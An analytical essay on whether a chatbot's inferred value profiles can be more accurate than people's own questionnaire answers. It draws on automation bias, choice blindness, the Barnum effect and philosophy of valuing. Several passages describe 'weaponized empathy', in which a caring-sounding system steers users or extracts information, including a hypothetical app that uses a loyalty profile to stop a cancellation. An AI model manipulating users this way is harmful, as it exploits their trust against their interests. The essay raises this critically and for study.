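He first rated national security 5 on the questionnaire. In the interview, he chose his own chart over the AI's without knowing which was which. Then he read the AI's rating of 2 and the reason for it, and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

He explicitly agreed only that he doesn't think about the subject. Yun and colleagues write that he "seemed to accept" the model's response, and later in the interview he conceded that the model sometimes captured his actual stance better than his self-report had. But they don't give a new score for the item, so it isn't clear whether he would have moved to a 2 or only to a 4.

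He may have discovered something about himself. A stable country is easy to approve of on a questionnaire, but if values are supposed to guide people's lives, there is reason to doubt one he never thinks about. He was already suspicious of his survey answers, which he thought could be a coping mechanism. He described talking himself into his choice of a PhD while a wish to be rich showed in his chats. He thought the model may have picked up "what I really believe versus what I want".

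He may instead have given up a correct answer because the model's explanation was fluent. Its premise was true, since he doesn't think about national security, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because people can value things they rarely think about, such as their kidneys. The model also wrote its reasons in the first person, as if he were speaking, so agreeing may have felt more like remembering something than deferring to a machine.

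Yun and colleagues call the episode a clear example of automation bias. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, add that several participants noticed the bias in themselves "even as it was happening". Yet both papers also present the doctoral student's chats as possibly revealing what he really believed. He could be right about money and wrong about national security, but neither paper offers a way to tell where he is right and where he is wrong.

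Most evidence on automation bias comes from tasks with known answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation work with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered objective questions with a model's help, and explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. If explanations of values work similarly, the doctoral student's agreement is poor evidence for the 2, since a paragraph arguing for another number might have persuaded him too.

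But these experimenters knew which suggestions were wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be subjective or only partly correct, which makes overreliance harder to measure. Whether the student's change of mind was a bias or a discovery depends on whether his 5 was right, and the study has no independent measure of how much he values national security.

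The history graduate, who hadn't discussed national security directly either, admired the model's case for giving him a 5, so each man found the explanation he read convincing. The researchers could also have asked the model to argue for giving the doctoral student a 5. If he had accepted that argument just as readily, his agreement with the first one would mean little. Other researchers have tested people with deliberately false feedback, but everyone in the chatbot study saw the model's real scores and reasons.

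The study also had no group that reconsidered its questionnaire answers without seeing the AI's, so some people might have changed a few answers just because they looked at them again. It is similarly unclear why participants in Shang and colleagues' study adjusted their self-ratings while reviewing a profile and the evidence for it. The evidence may have corrected their mistakes, or it may have swayed them.

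### Companies, and "weaponized empathy"

Correcting every error would not have removed one of the participants' main worries, which was that companies would use the technology to build value profiles. Seventeen of the twenty were concerned about this, though fourteen did not feel uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed. The average level of concern was 4.10 on a five-point scale. The chats also included information about people who had not agreed to take part, such as the politics of one participant's mother and the habits of another's roommate.

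Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, found a similar pattern among 18 regular ChatGPT users, who judged 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or was used in a way they didn't expect. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the company that ran the chatbot doing so. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, while others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it. A model that made more accurate inferences would help the first group but could make matters worse for the second.

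Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for a system that sounds caring and understanding but aims to steer people or get information out of them. Such a system could represent someone's values perfectly and still act against their interests. Suppose an app correctly infers that one of its users values loyalty highly. When he tries to cancel his subscription, it tells him how much their conversations have meant. The app's profile of him is accurate, but a less accurate one would have served him better because the appeal would have failed.

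They anticipate the objection that people influence one another all the time. They answer that human motives such as status, affection or money are familiar, and that people have evolved ways of noticing when something is wrong. With a chatbot, the reader has only text and can't see what its developers trained it to achieve. The chatbot also risks nothing itself. Friends and salesmen deceive people successfully too, and the company behind a chatbot has a reputation to lose, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a chatbot can draw on a month of a person's private conversations, which a salesman rarely has.

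Yun and colleagues didn't observe weaponized empathy in the full sense. They based their warning about it on scenarios from the interviews and on how persuasive the explanations were, and they write that their study had no hidden objectives. That claim needs qualifying, because Day followed session plans with goals for drawing each person out, and participants learned about these plans only later. In the companion study of the same chatbot, which 19 of the 20 also joined, half of the 22 participants felt that Day had an agenda of its own.

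As a safeguard, Yun and colleagues propose separating support from suggestions and letting users read a system's reasoning to work out its intentions. But they report that participants who could read the reasoning had no way to judge whether it served them or some hidden aim. A company that wanted to exploit its users could presumably make the displayed reasons sound caring.

### Adding friction to explanations

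Yun and colleagues want to keep the explanations, since they also helped people find misread questions, but add what they call friction, meaning features that make people stop and test an explanation before they accept it. A system could give reasons against its score as well as for it, show how uncertain it is, and link each claim to the messages behind it. It could also ask for the person's view before showing its own, or answer more slowly.

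For the doctoral student's item, such an explanation might be that his 70 messages contain nothing about national security, and that this fits someone who doesn't care about it just as well as someone who has had no reason to bring it up. He would then have seen an argument for his own answer.

He had already faced some of this friction. He had chosen 5 before he saw the model's 2, and the interface showed the model's confidence in each score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that people over-rely on AI less if they decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first doesn't seem to have protected him, perhaps partly because he had given only a number and had no written reasons to compare with the model's paragraph. Asking him to write a sentence about why he chose 5 might have worked better.

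*Trusting the Tool* also cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This could be why the explanation based on the kebab wasn't persuasive. Anyone can see that a cheap lunch is weak evidence about whether someone wants to be rich. But to check the explanation about national security, the student had to work out how much he cared about national security, which was the original question.

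Links to the evidence look more promising, at least when the AI infers a value from a person's silence on a subject. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers, and so did visible inconsistencies in an explanation. If a score was based on a subject that never came up, there would be no sources to show, and the student would have seen that before reading a fluent account of why he doesn't care.

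In their later paper, Yun and colleagues prefer transparency on demand, where conversation stays natural by default and users can inspect the system's reasoning in stages. They chose this partly because revealing Day's plans had empowered some participants and disenchanted others. This approach would spare people constant interruptions, but the doctoral student changed his mind while inspecting the reasons, so being able to look isn't enough by itself.

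Neither paper tests whether friction changes what people accept. A trial would have to count the good corrections that friction prevents as well as the bad ones. For example, a warning strong enough to keep the doctoral student at 5 might also have stopped the trade marketer from noticing that she had misread the question.

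## Caring for nature without acting on it: which account is the original?

When the historian compared her 5 for caring for nature with the model's 2, she told the interviewers that she cares for nature "a lot" but is "not doing much to contribute to the cause". Yun and colleagues report that she found this distinction fair. Unlike the doctoral student, she stood by her own answer, but she thought the low score reflected something true. Whether the 5 or the 2 better describes what she values depends on what valuing is, and philosophers and economists have given incompatible answers.

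### What the item asks

Some of the disagreement may be about wording. The questionnaire has one item on caring for nature and another on taking part in activities to defend it. Someone who cares a lot and does little could give the first a 5 and the second a 2, so if the model marked her down for inaction, it put a reasonable score on the wrong item. The paper doesn't give her answers to the other nature items, so she may already have made the distinction there. The participants' alpha for nature was .73, which by the formula for alpha implies an average correlation of about .47 between the three items. With a correlation of that size, some people could easily score high on caring and low on taking part.

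"Care for" is also ambiguous. It can mean being fond of something or looking after it, as a nurse cares for a patient. In the second sense, a low score is reasonable for someone who never does anything to look after a river.

The model may not have based the historian's score of 2 on her inaction. The paper doesn't give the model's reasons and comments only that it stuck rigidly to what people had talked about. The model had her messages but no record of how she spent her weekends. She brought up the inaction herself, so she may have found a better justification for the 2 than the model had.

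Her case is also unusual. Only four of the 63 pairs of answers on nature were three or more points apart (calculated from the published percentages), and two of those four must be hers and the cafe cashier's. Her case is therefore a poor guide to how well the model infers care for nature in general, but it separates caring from acting more clearly than most.

### Judging by what she does

In economics, the theory of revealed preference would favour the model's account. Paul Samuelson (1938), in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, proposed describing consumers by their choices alone. Someone who picks one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. By this reasoning, if the historian had free Saturdays and a river clean-up nearby but spent those Saturdays on something else, she preferred something else. Ticking a 5 required no sacrifice,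 unlike giving up a Saturday.

But a choice only shows how she ranked the options she thought she had, given what each would have required of her at the time. If she skipped the clean-up to meet a deadline, she ranked nature below the deadline that week, but she could still value it above nearly everything else in her life. She may also think one more volunteer makes no difference, in which case she'd stay at home however much she cared. To defend the 2 on these grounds, someone would need to know what she had turned down and why, and the study didn't collect that information.

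In a post carried by downes.ca (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to value something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern, "a certain type of habitual posture toward the world". Reactions could include anger at a polluted stream, or a pang when the council fells a tree. If the historian has the feelings but not the habits, she has part of the pattern, and neither number describes her well. This account seems right, but it gives no rule for weighing such feelings against a missed clean-up, and the questionnaire still requires a single number.

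### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) examines what people want to want. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. It defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that produces action. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving.

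The historian could be a much milder case. On most Saturdays her desire to stay at home wins, and she may wish that it didn't. If so, her inaction is a poor guide to her values, and the 5 is nearer the truth. But "not doing much" could express regret or just be an observation, and only regret would suggest a second-order volition. An interviewer could have found out by asking whether she wished she did more.

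Frankfurt wrote about free will, and David Lewis used a similar idea in a theory of value. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value, and defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. On that view, the historian can value nature even if she has little desire to do anything about it, provided she wants that desire to be stronger.

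Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objects that higher-order desires are "simply further desires", with no special authority unless the person identifies with them too. The historian might want to care about nature because her friends do, and it's hard to see why that wish should represent her better than her love of quiet Saturdays. Watson also points out that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned from birth, might have effective second-order volitions, so other people can instill higher-order desires too.

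### Judging something good without being moved by it

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) separates valuing from wanting. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, a person who acts unfreely fails to get what she most values because of her own "motivational system". For Watson, valuing comes from her judgement about what is worth doing. One of his examples is a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing good in doing it. The historian may see the good in defending nature but feel little urge to do it. If so, Watson's account supports her 5.

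If the historian felt too little urge to act, her judgement might seem insincere. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith argues that someone who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. That motivation can be outweighed, so the historian can meet this condition without ever going to a clean-up, as long as she has some desire to go that her other work outweighs.

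Smith also allows for cases, taken from Michael Stocker, in which tiredness, illness or despair leaves people able to see all the good they could do but without the will to do it. He compares these to how such states can stop people from drawing an inference they would normally draw. If the historian is well rested and still feels nothing, there is more reason to doubt her 5.

She may only be recognising a norm. Smith discusses Philippa Foot's example of the etiquette rule that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the same way. Someone can know this rule without wanting to follow it, so Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. Among educated people in their twenties, caring for nature is probably close to good manners, and some 5s may record only that the respondent knows this. Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people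 can fail to value what they judge valuable. The main problem with relying on judgement alone is that it counts people as valuing whatever they sincerely approve of.

### A better-informed historian

Other philosophers look to what a person would want if she knew more, so the historian and the model could both be wrong. In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a version of Lonnie with full information about himself and his situation. This version would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. A model reading Lonnie's messages would infer that he wants milk, and Lonnie would agree, so their accounts would match even though milk is bad for him.

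Lewis applies a similar test to values. He defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For the historian, these might include knowing what a month of restoring wetlands is like. With that knowledge, she might care more about nature than about her career, or find that she had only ever liked reading about nature.

But nobody can consult the ideal historian. Lewis says his definition leaves open which conditions are ideal, so anyone who wants to overrule the actual historian can choose conditions that suit them. A company could claim that its users would value its products if they were better informed. These theories also mostly aim to explain what is good or right, not what somebody values now. The actual historian might get excellent advice from a profile of the ideal one, but it would be misleading to show it to her as a description of herself.

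### No answer until somebody asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic give a reason to doubt that there is an original to compare the scores with. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), they offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets such as these:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

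Both bets are worth nine chips on average. The first comes to (11 × 12 − 24) ÷ 12, and the second to (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) ÷ 12. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. If people had been reporting a preference they already had, the way of asking shouldn't have reversed it.

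The historian may likewise have had no particular number for nature before the questionnaire. The portrait led her to think about what she cares about, and she answered 5. The interview then led her to think about what she does. Yun and colleagues come close to this view. They warn against assuming "a stable, discoverable self" that an AI system can uncover, since conversation may help to construct that self.

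But people have had years to form a view about nature, while pricing gambles with casino chips is unfamiliar. Someone who has been a vegetarian for twenty years for the sake of animals already has a position when she gets a questionnaire. Construction could also explain why the historian said 5 rather than 4 without explaining why she said 5 rather than 1. I expect the exact rating to depend on the question more than the general direction does.

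Most of these accounts support the 5 for the item as worded, assuming the historian feels some pull towards nature or regrets doing so little. Revealed preference supports the 2, but only with evidence about her choices that the model probably didn't have.

### What her own word adds

So far, we have treated both scores as reports of a fact about the historian. Richard Moran argues that what people say about their own attitudes can be more than a report. His *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), a summary of his book on self-knowledge, begins with a puzzle. People usually know what they believe or intend without consulting evidence about themselves, and others give their word more weight because of this, even though a claim made without evidence would deserve less trust anywhere else.

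Moran's solution depends on two kinds of question. A theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", asks someone to discover a state of mind she already has. A deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", asks her to make up her mind. A person asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky rather than into herself, so she answers a question about her belief by answering one about the weather. Moran calls this transparency. She is entitled to answer this way only if her reasons for expecting rain determine what she believes. When they do, her answer is what Moran calls an avowal, which expresses a belief she has settled on and is responsible for.

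Moran's main example is belief, but he means the argument to cover other attitudes too. When the historian is asked whether nature matters to her, she can think about whether rivers and forests are worth protecting. If she concludes and says that they are, she has taken a position. Her friends can ask why she never turns up to anything, and she owes them some answer. The model's 2 commits nobody to anything, and if it is wrong, it is just a bad prediction. The model's first-person reasons only made its predictions look like avowals.

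The argument applies better to a plain statement that nature matters than to a rating of 5. By thinking about forests, the historian may become convinced that they are worth protecting, but she won't learn whether she is a 4 or a 5. The instruction to answer as you are, not as you would like to be, also encourages people to observe themselves. So her questionnaire answer is probably part avowal and part self-observation, and she has less authority over the second part.

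Jane Heal's review *Moran's Authority and Estrangement* (2004) describes a person who can diagnose her own states of mind as accurately as a very good psychoanalyst might. She could report a state correctly without endorsing or identifying with it, much as she might report somebody else's. If the historian simply accepted a perfectly accurate value profile, she would be in the same position, knowing that she valued nature at 2 in the way she knows her blood type.

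Heal also objects that Moran makes people sound too much in charge, when factors beyond their control largely form their minds. Moran agrees in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004) that most beliefs don't come from deliberation. He needs to claim only that people can sometimes reach a conclusion by weighing reasons. He calls this capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect", and says that a person's authority extends only as far as her reasons really determine her attitudes.

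Moran's account can also count against the historian. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler looks only at his past relapses, he treats his resolution as one more fact for predicting what he will do, even though it is up to him to keep it, but he is fooling himself if he ignores them. Sartre calls it bad faith to switch between these views to escape the demands of both. The historian would be acting in bad faith if she claimed nature as a commitment when asked what she stood for, then treated her inaction as a fixed trait when asked why she stayed at home. But Moran doesn't think that looking at oneself from outside is always an evasion. He accepts Heal's example of someone who considers a past failure before agreeing to a difficult task, and the historian could find the model's 2 useful in the same way.

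### How poorly people know themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know why they do things. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with plausible theories, much as an observer would.

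This evidence weakens the historian's 5 less than it may seem to. The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but Nisbett and Wilson allow that people generally know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. Their findings would give more reason to doubt her if she explained why she does so little, for example by saying "I don't have time", which is the sort of plausible theory they had in mind.

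Schwitzgebel's doubts do apply to the 5. In *Self-Ignorance* (2012), he argues that people know their trivial attitudes well, such as a preference for one flavour of ice cream, but know much less about those that affect their self-image. It is flattering to believe that one cares for nature. If valuing is a broad pattern of action and reaction, sincerely saying "I care" is one small part of that pattern, and the speaker may be badly placed to see the rest.

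Moran could reply that when the historian said she cares, she was taking a position she ought to live up to, not guessing at a pattern. I think both can be right, because the historian can have authority over what she stands for and still be a poor judge of what she will do next Saturday. But her authority weakens if the position never affects anything. If she had ten years of easy opportunities and neither acted nor regretted it, her friends could fairly conclude that she had only been saying she cared.

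### Whether an AI could know her values better

Yun and colleagues ask whether AI will one day know people's values better than people themselves do. They answer that it could not as of late 2025, but that the technology is approaching a threshold. As evidence, they cite the model's agreement with people's own answers and the five participants who preferred the AI's chart. The agreement can't support this conclusion, because when people's own answers are the standard, every difference counts as the model's mistake and even a perfect model can only match them. The five preferences are more relevant, but the participants may have accepted a chart that was inaccurate.

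A fair comparison of the two accounts needs a standard that neither side controls, such as what the person goes on to do. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*, used people's Facebook likes to estimate their personality traits. For some life outcomes, the computer's estimates were better predictors than the people's own ratings of themselves. This may not carry over to values, but it could be tested. The historian and the model could each predict how many hours and how much money she would give to environmental causes over the next year. I wouldn't be surprised if the model's predictions were better, given enough information about her. Its account of how far nature influences her behaviour would then be more accurate than her own.

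An AI system could also help her notice things, which requires much less accuracy. Seeing the 2 led the historian to separate caring from contributing, though it was arguably the wrong score for the item. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, argues that language models can be valuable for this kind of self-exploration. She also warns of narrative deference, in which people defer to the system's story about them, and of stories that lose touch with reality. She discusses a related problem with self-tracking devices, whose numbers impose a framework that can crowd out other ways of understanding oneself. A chart of 19 values has no place for "cares a lot, does little", and someone who learned about herself only from the chart might never think to say it.

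But knowing what the historian will do doesn't settle what she should care about. Suppose a flawless system predicts that she will give nature two Saturdays a year for the rest of her life. She still has to decide whether to go to the clean-up this week, and the prediction doesn't help her judge whether the river is worth cleaning. If she stays at home because the system predicted she would, she is making the gambler's mistake. The claim that AI knows her values better than she does misses this point, because it treats her decision about what to value as a fact that somebody could look up.

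*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) defends the person's authority differently, though it concerns emotions. It argues that nobody should give a measurement more authority than the instrument's resolution supports, and that no outside system can, even in principle, determine what an emotion means to the person who has it. It also argues that interpretation should by default remain with that person, because wrong attributions can distort how people understand themselves. For values, the claim about what is possible in principle seems too strong, since much of what nature means to the historian would show in how she lived. If her authority depended on the weakness of the instruments, it would shrink as they improved. Moran's argument doesn't have this problem, because even a perfect instrument couldn't make up her mind for her.

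The participants disagreed about how well messages reveal a person. Yun and colleagues asked them whether they would know a stranger well after going through all of the stranger's private messages. Eight said yes, four said no and eight gave mixed answers. The historian, who described her own work as "going through dead dudes' messages", said that a biographer can feel that she really knows someone but should be skeptical of that feeling. Unlike the people she writes about, the historian could correct the model's account of her. She said that she cares about nature but admitted that she does little about it.

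## People who accept a false account of their own views

The historian could correct the model's account of her because she noticed where it went wrong. A developer who asks users to approve their own value profiles is counting on all of them to do the same. But their approval, or endorsement, is evidence of accuracy only if they would have turned down an inaccurate profile. A simple ratio expresses this:

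strength of the evidence = chance of accepting a true profile ÷ chance of accepting a false one

Suppose people accept 95% of true profiles and 19% of false ones. A user's approval then multiplies the odds that the profile is true by five, the ratio of the two rates. If people accept 95% of the false ones too, the ratio is 1, and the developer learns nothing from their approval. Estimating how often people accept false profiles requires giving them accounts of themselves that the experimenter knows to be false, and psychologists have done this in several ways.

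### A survey that reversed people's answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people who were walking through a park. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half of them got general principles, and the rest got issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it is wrong to shelter immigrants whom the government has ordered to leave. The survey, attached to a clipboard, relied on a magic trick:

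1. A slip of paper on the first page carried the original statements. Light glue held it over a printed set of the same statements with their meaning reversed.
2. The participant rated the statements on the first page, then folded it over the back of the clipboard to reach the second.
3. Stronger glue on the back of the clipboard caught the slip.
4. When the participant turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind. The ratings hadn't changed, but some of them now stood next to the opposite statement.
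5. The experimenter asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each answer aloud ("so you do agree that...").

Someone who had given an 8 to a ban on mass government surveillance of email would now see that 8 beside a statement in favour of the surveillance.

The researchers counted a change as noticed if the person objected at once, blamed a misreading, or said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Even by this generous measure, people noticed only about 47% of the changes, and 69% of the participants missed at least one of their two. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who objected thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

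Indifference doesn't explain why people missed changes to their answers. The missed changes had moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and people missed nearly a third of the changes to answers of 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing changes than the others. Politically active people noticed more changes at the time if the statements were about current issues than if they were about general principles, so having thought about the particular question before probably helps.

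Many participants then argued for the view they had just rejected. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and placed each one on the scale. For the changes that participants had missed, their ratings correlated at .71 with the reversed answers. 53% of the participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once.

People accepted about 53% of the altered answers. If they had accepted every unaltered one, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9, so a participant's acceptance would not quite double the odds that the answer was the one they had originally given.

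Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a swapped choice. In the first experiment on it, described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people picked the more attractive of two faces and sometimes received the other photograph. They missed 87% of the swaps as they happened. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test with 50 people choosing the better of two AI answers, and they missed 91%. But people have little reason to remember their choice between two unfamiliar texts, so the moral survey is a better guide to how they would treat a false account of their values.

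Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that people who miss a reversal had no real attitude in the first place, since that would mean about half the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day. They suggest the results may partly reflect openness on complex questions. Someone can lean towards banning surveillance and still see the case for allowing it. The participants also had good reason to believe the false answers were theirs, because the answers were in their own marks on a form they had just filled in.

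### How long a false answer lasts

People might go along with a false answer during a short conversation without it affecting them afterwards. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested whether it would influence a further decision. During a Swedish election campaign, they asked people how they intended to vote and had them fill in a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly altered the answers to put each person in the opposite camp, discussed the altered answers with them, added up the false score and asked again how they would vote. People detected at most 22% of the altered replies, and the researchers report that voting intentions shifted. Because they asked both times in the same session, the study doesn't show whether the shift lasted or changed how anyone voted.

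*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which used a similar trick in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Wu found that some people who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Part of the original view can evidently survive even when the person accepts the false one. A system that asked users how sure they were of each score, or why they agreed with it, might detect doubts that it would miss if it only asked whether they agreed.

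*Self-delivered misinformation* measured how accepting altered answers affected people's later answers, though it studied memory rather than views. Fifty-four volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers altered some answers, discussed them with the volunteers and then handed out a second questionnaire. When people had accepted an altered answer, their second answer moved towards it 68% of the time, whereas 19% of unaltered answers changed.

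This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. When people barely remember something, they are more likely to accept a false answer about it, but they are also more likely to change their answer without being tricked. Witnesses to a film also differ from people reporting their values, because the film can show that a witness's new answer is wrong. If someone in the park came to favour surveillance after arguing for it, the new opinion might be sincere, even though it began with a false answer on a slip of paper.

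### One personality sketch for thirty-nine students

People can also accept an account that is true of them but equally true of most other people. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, demonstrated this in his introductory psychology class. He had 39 students fill in a test on such things as their ideal person's hobbies and secret hopes. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. Forer seated the students apart so that nobody would see a neighbour's copy.

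On a scale from 0 to 5, 16 students gave the sketch a 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics, 18 gave it a 4, and only five rated it lower. The average was about 4.3. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted about ten of the 13. A selection shows how much the statements differed:

| Statement | True | False | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
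| Tends to be self-critical | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| Prefers some change and variety | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes pride in independent thinking | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| Has security as a major goal | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Has some rather unrealistic aspirations | 12 | 9 | 18 |

Most of the students were probably right to accept most of these statements. Their mistake was to treat the sketch as a successful reading of their own personality, when it would have fitted other students equally well. Forer argues that people share most traits but differ in how important each trait is within the person and how strong it is compared with other people. The chatbot study's results for self-direction of thought fit this argument, since the model's answers would have come almost as close to another person's answers as to the user's own. Many users could therefore accept a profile that told all of them "you think for yourself".

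Forer also found that overall judgements were less reliable than judgements of single statements. The harshest student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test that had supposedly produced it a 4. Similarly, a user may approve a chart of 19 values as a whole but disagree with several of the scores. Asking about each score separately would help, but even if the user agreed with all 19, that would be weak evidence if most people would have agreed with the same scores.

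Because people may accept a false account of their own views, a researcher has to show them profiles that belong to somebody else. Dickson and Kelly's *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* reviews many studies of this effect, which Forer found. The chatbot study partly guarded against it by including a persona with random values, but the only false version of the AI's chart was its mirror image, which is easy to reject. For example, the mirror image of a typical young person's chart might put owning expensive things above being a loyal friend. Asking participants to pick out their own AI chart from among those of five other participants would be a harder and more informative test.

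### When the account comes from an AI

People who know that a machine produced an account of them have less reason to trust it than people who see their own handwriting. In a workplace study by Shang and colleagues, people compared a model's scores for their communication style with their own. The researchers coded 411 reviews of individual traits. In 141, the person clearly agreed with the model. In another 215, the person disagreed at first and then reached a clear decision. Of those 215, people kept their own rating in 142, looked for a compromise in 42 and adopted the model's score in 31, or about 14%.

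Shang and colleagues regard many of the revised ratings as corrections of people's biases about themselves, and conclude that the agreement they measured before the reviews was a lower bound. But the model searched 90 days of meetings and messages for a few excerpts that showed each trait. With that much material, it could probably have found excerpts to support many wrong scores too, and people might have revised their ratings in response.

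Some people may have accepted the model's account partly because it flattered them. The model tended to overrate desirable traits, and some people concluded that they had been too modest. One said, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". Others accepted less pleasant corrections, including one who admitted having been tenser in some conversations than the self-rating suggested. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback on their survey answers made voters see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to competing candidates. Flattery may have helped there too, because the researchers had presented this openness as a good thing. They note that people might have reacted differently if told that they were "wishy-washy".

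Positive accounts can also backfire. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI system restated people's negative thoughts more hopefully, in the first person, as if it were them. One participant objected that it was "putting words in my mouth", and another that it knew nothing about them beyond the text. A third compared praise from the AI to praise from a stranger, whose opinion wouldn't matter. People apparently aren't flattered by a hopeful account if they think it denies what they feel.

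Good writing may persuade people to accept an account of their views more reliably than praise does. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI-written version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%). In 1,477 cases, about a third of the total, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They may have been right, since many people know what they think but struggle to express it well. But the paper is mainly about how such help distorts the way others see the writers and their opinions, so the writers' approval didn't guarantee that readers would get an accurate impression.

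None of these studies measures how often people accept a false AI profile of themselves. To measure this, researchers would have to give some people their own AI profile, others a generic one and others a false one, all equally well written and with equally convincing excerpts. Comparing the three acceptance rates would show how well users' approval indicates that a profile is accurate, and varying the flattery and the excerpts would show how each affects approval.

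### Values cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method that relies heavily on endorsement. They wanted to collect people's values to train language models, and they considered words such as "honesty" too vague because people who value honesty may pay attention to quite different things. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to an end. When someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend, wanting a place that allows intimacy expresses a value, while needing it to be open does not.

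The method records such criteria on a "values card" in five steps:

1. The person picks a difficult question that somebody might put to a chatbot, and says what a good answer should consider. One of the three questions came from a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks about the person's own choices, stories from their life or people they admire, to find out what they pay attention to when they choose.
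3. The chatbot checks that these things matter to the person in themselves.
4. The system drafts a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.
5. The person confirms the card or asks for changes.

Participants then read stories GPT-4 had written about people who moved from the value on one card to the value on another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues combined these judgements into a "moral graph", which is meant to guide a model's behaviour.

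The researchers tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, who took a median of 15 minutes. Of these, 97% arrived at a card and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. In 2024 the researchers wrote that they were training a model on a larger moral graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it.

The 89.1% figure has the same weakness as the 4.3 rating that Forer's students gave their sketch. The trial didn't include cards that contradicted what people had told the chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have felt represented by a wrong card.

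A procedure for removing duplicates came closer to such a test. After each interview, the system drafted a card and looked for an earlier one that seemed to express the same value. If it found a match, it showed the person that earlier card, drafted for somebody else, and 95% of people felt that this card represented them well. The trial ended with 85 distinct cards. If each person who arrived at a card contributed one, the system must have matched about 400 of some 485 people to an existing card.

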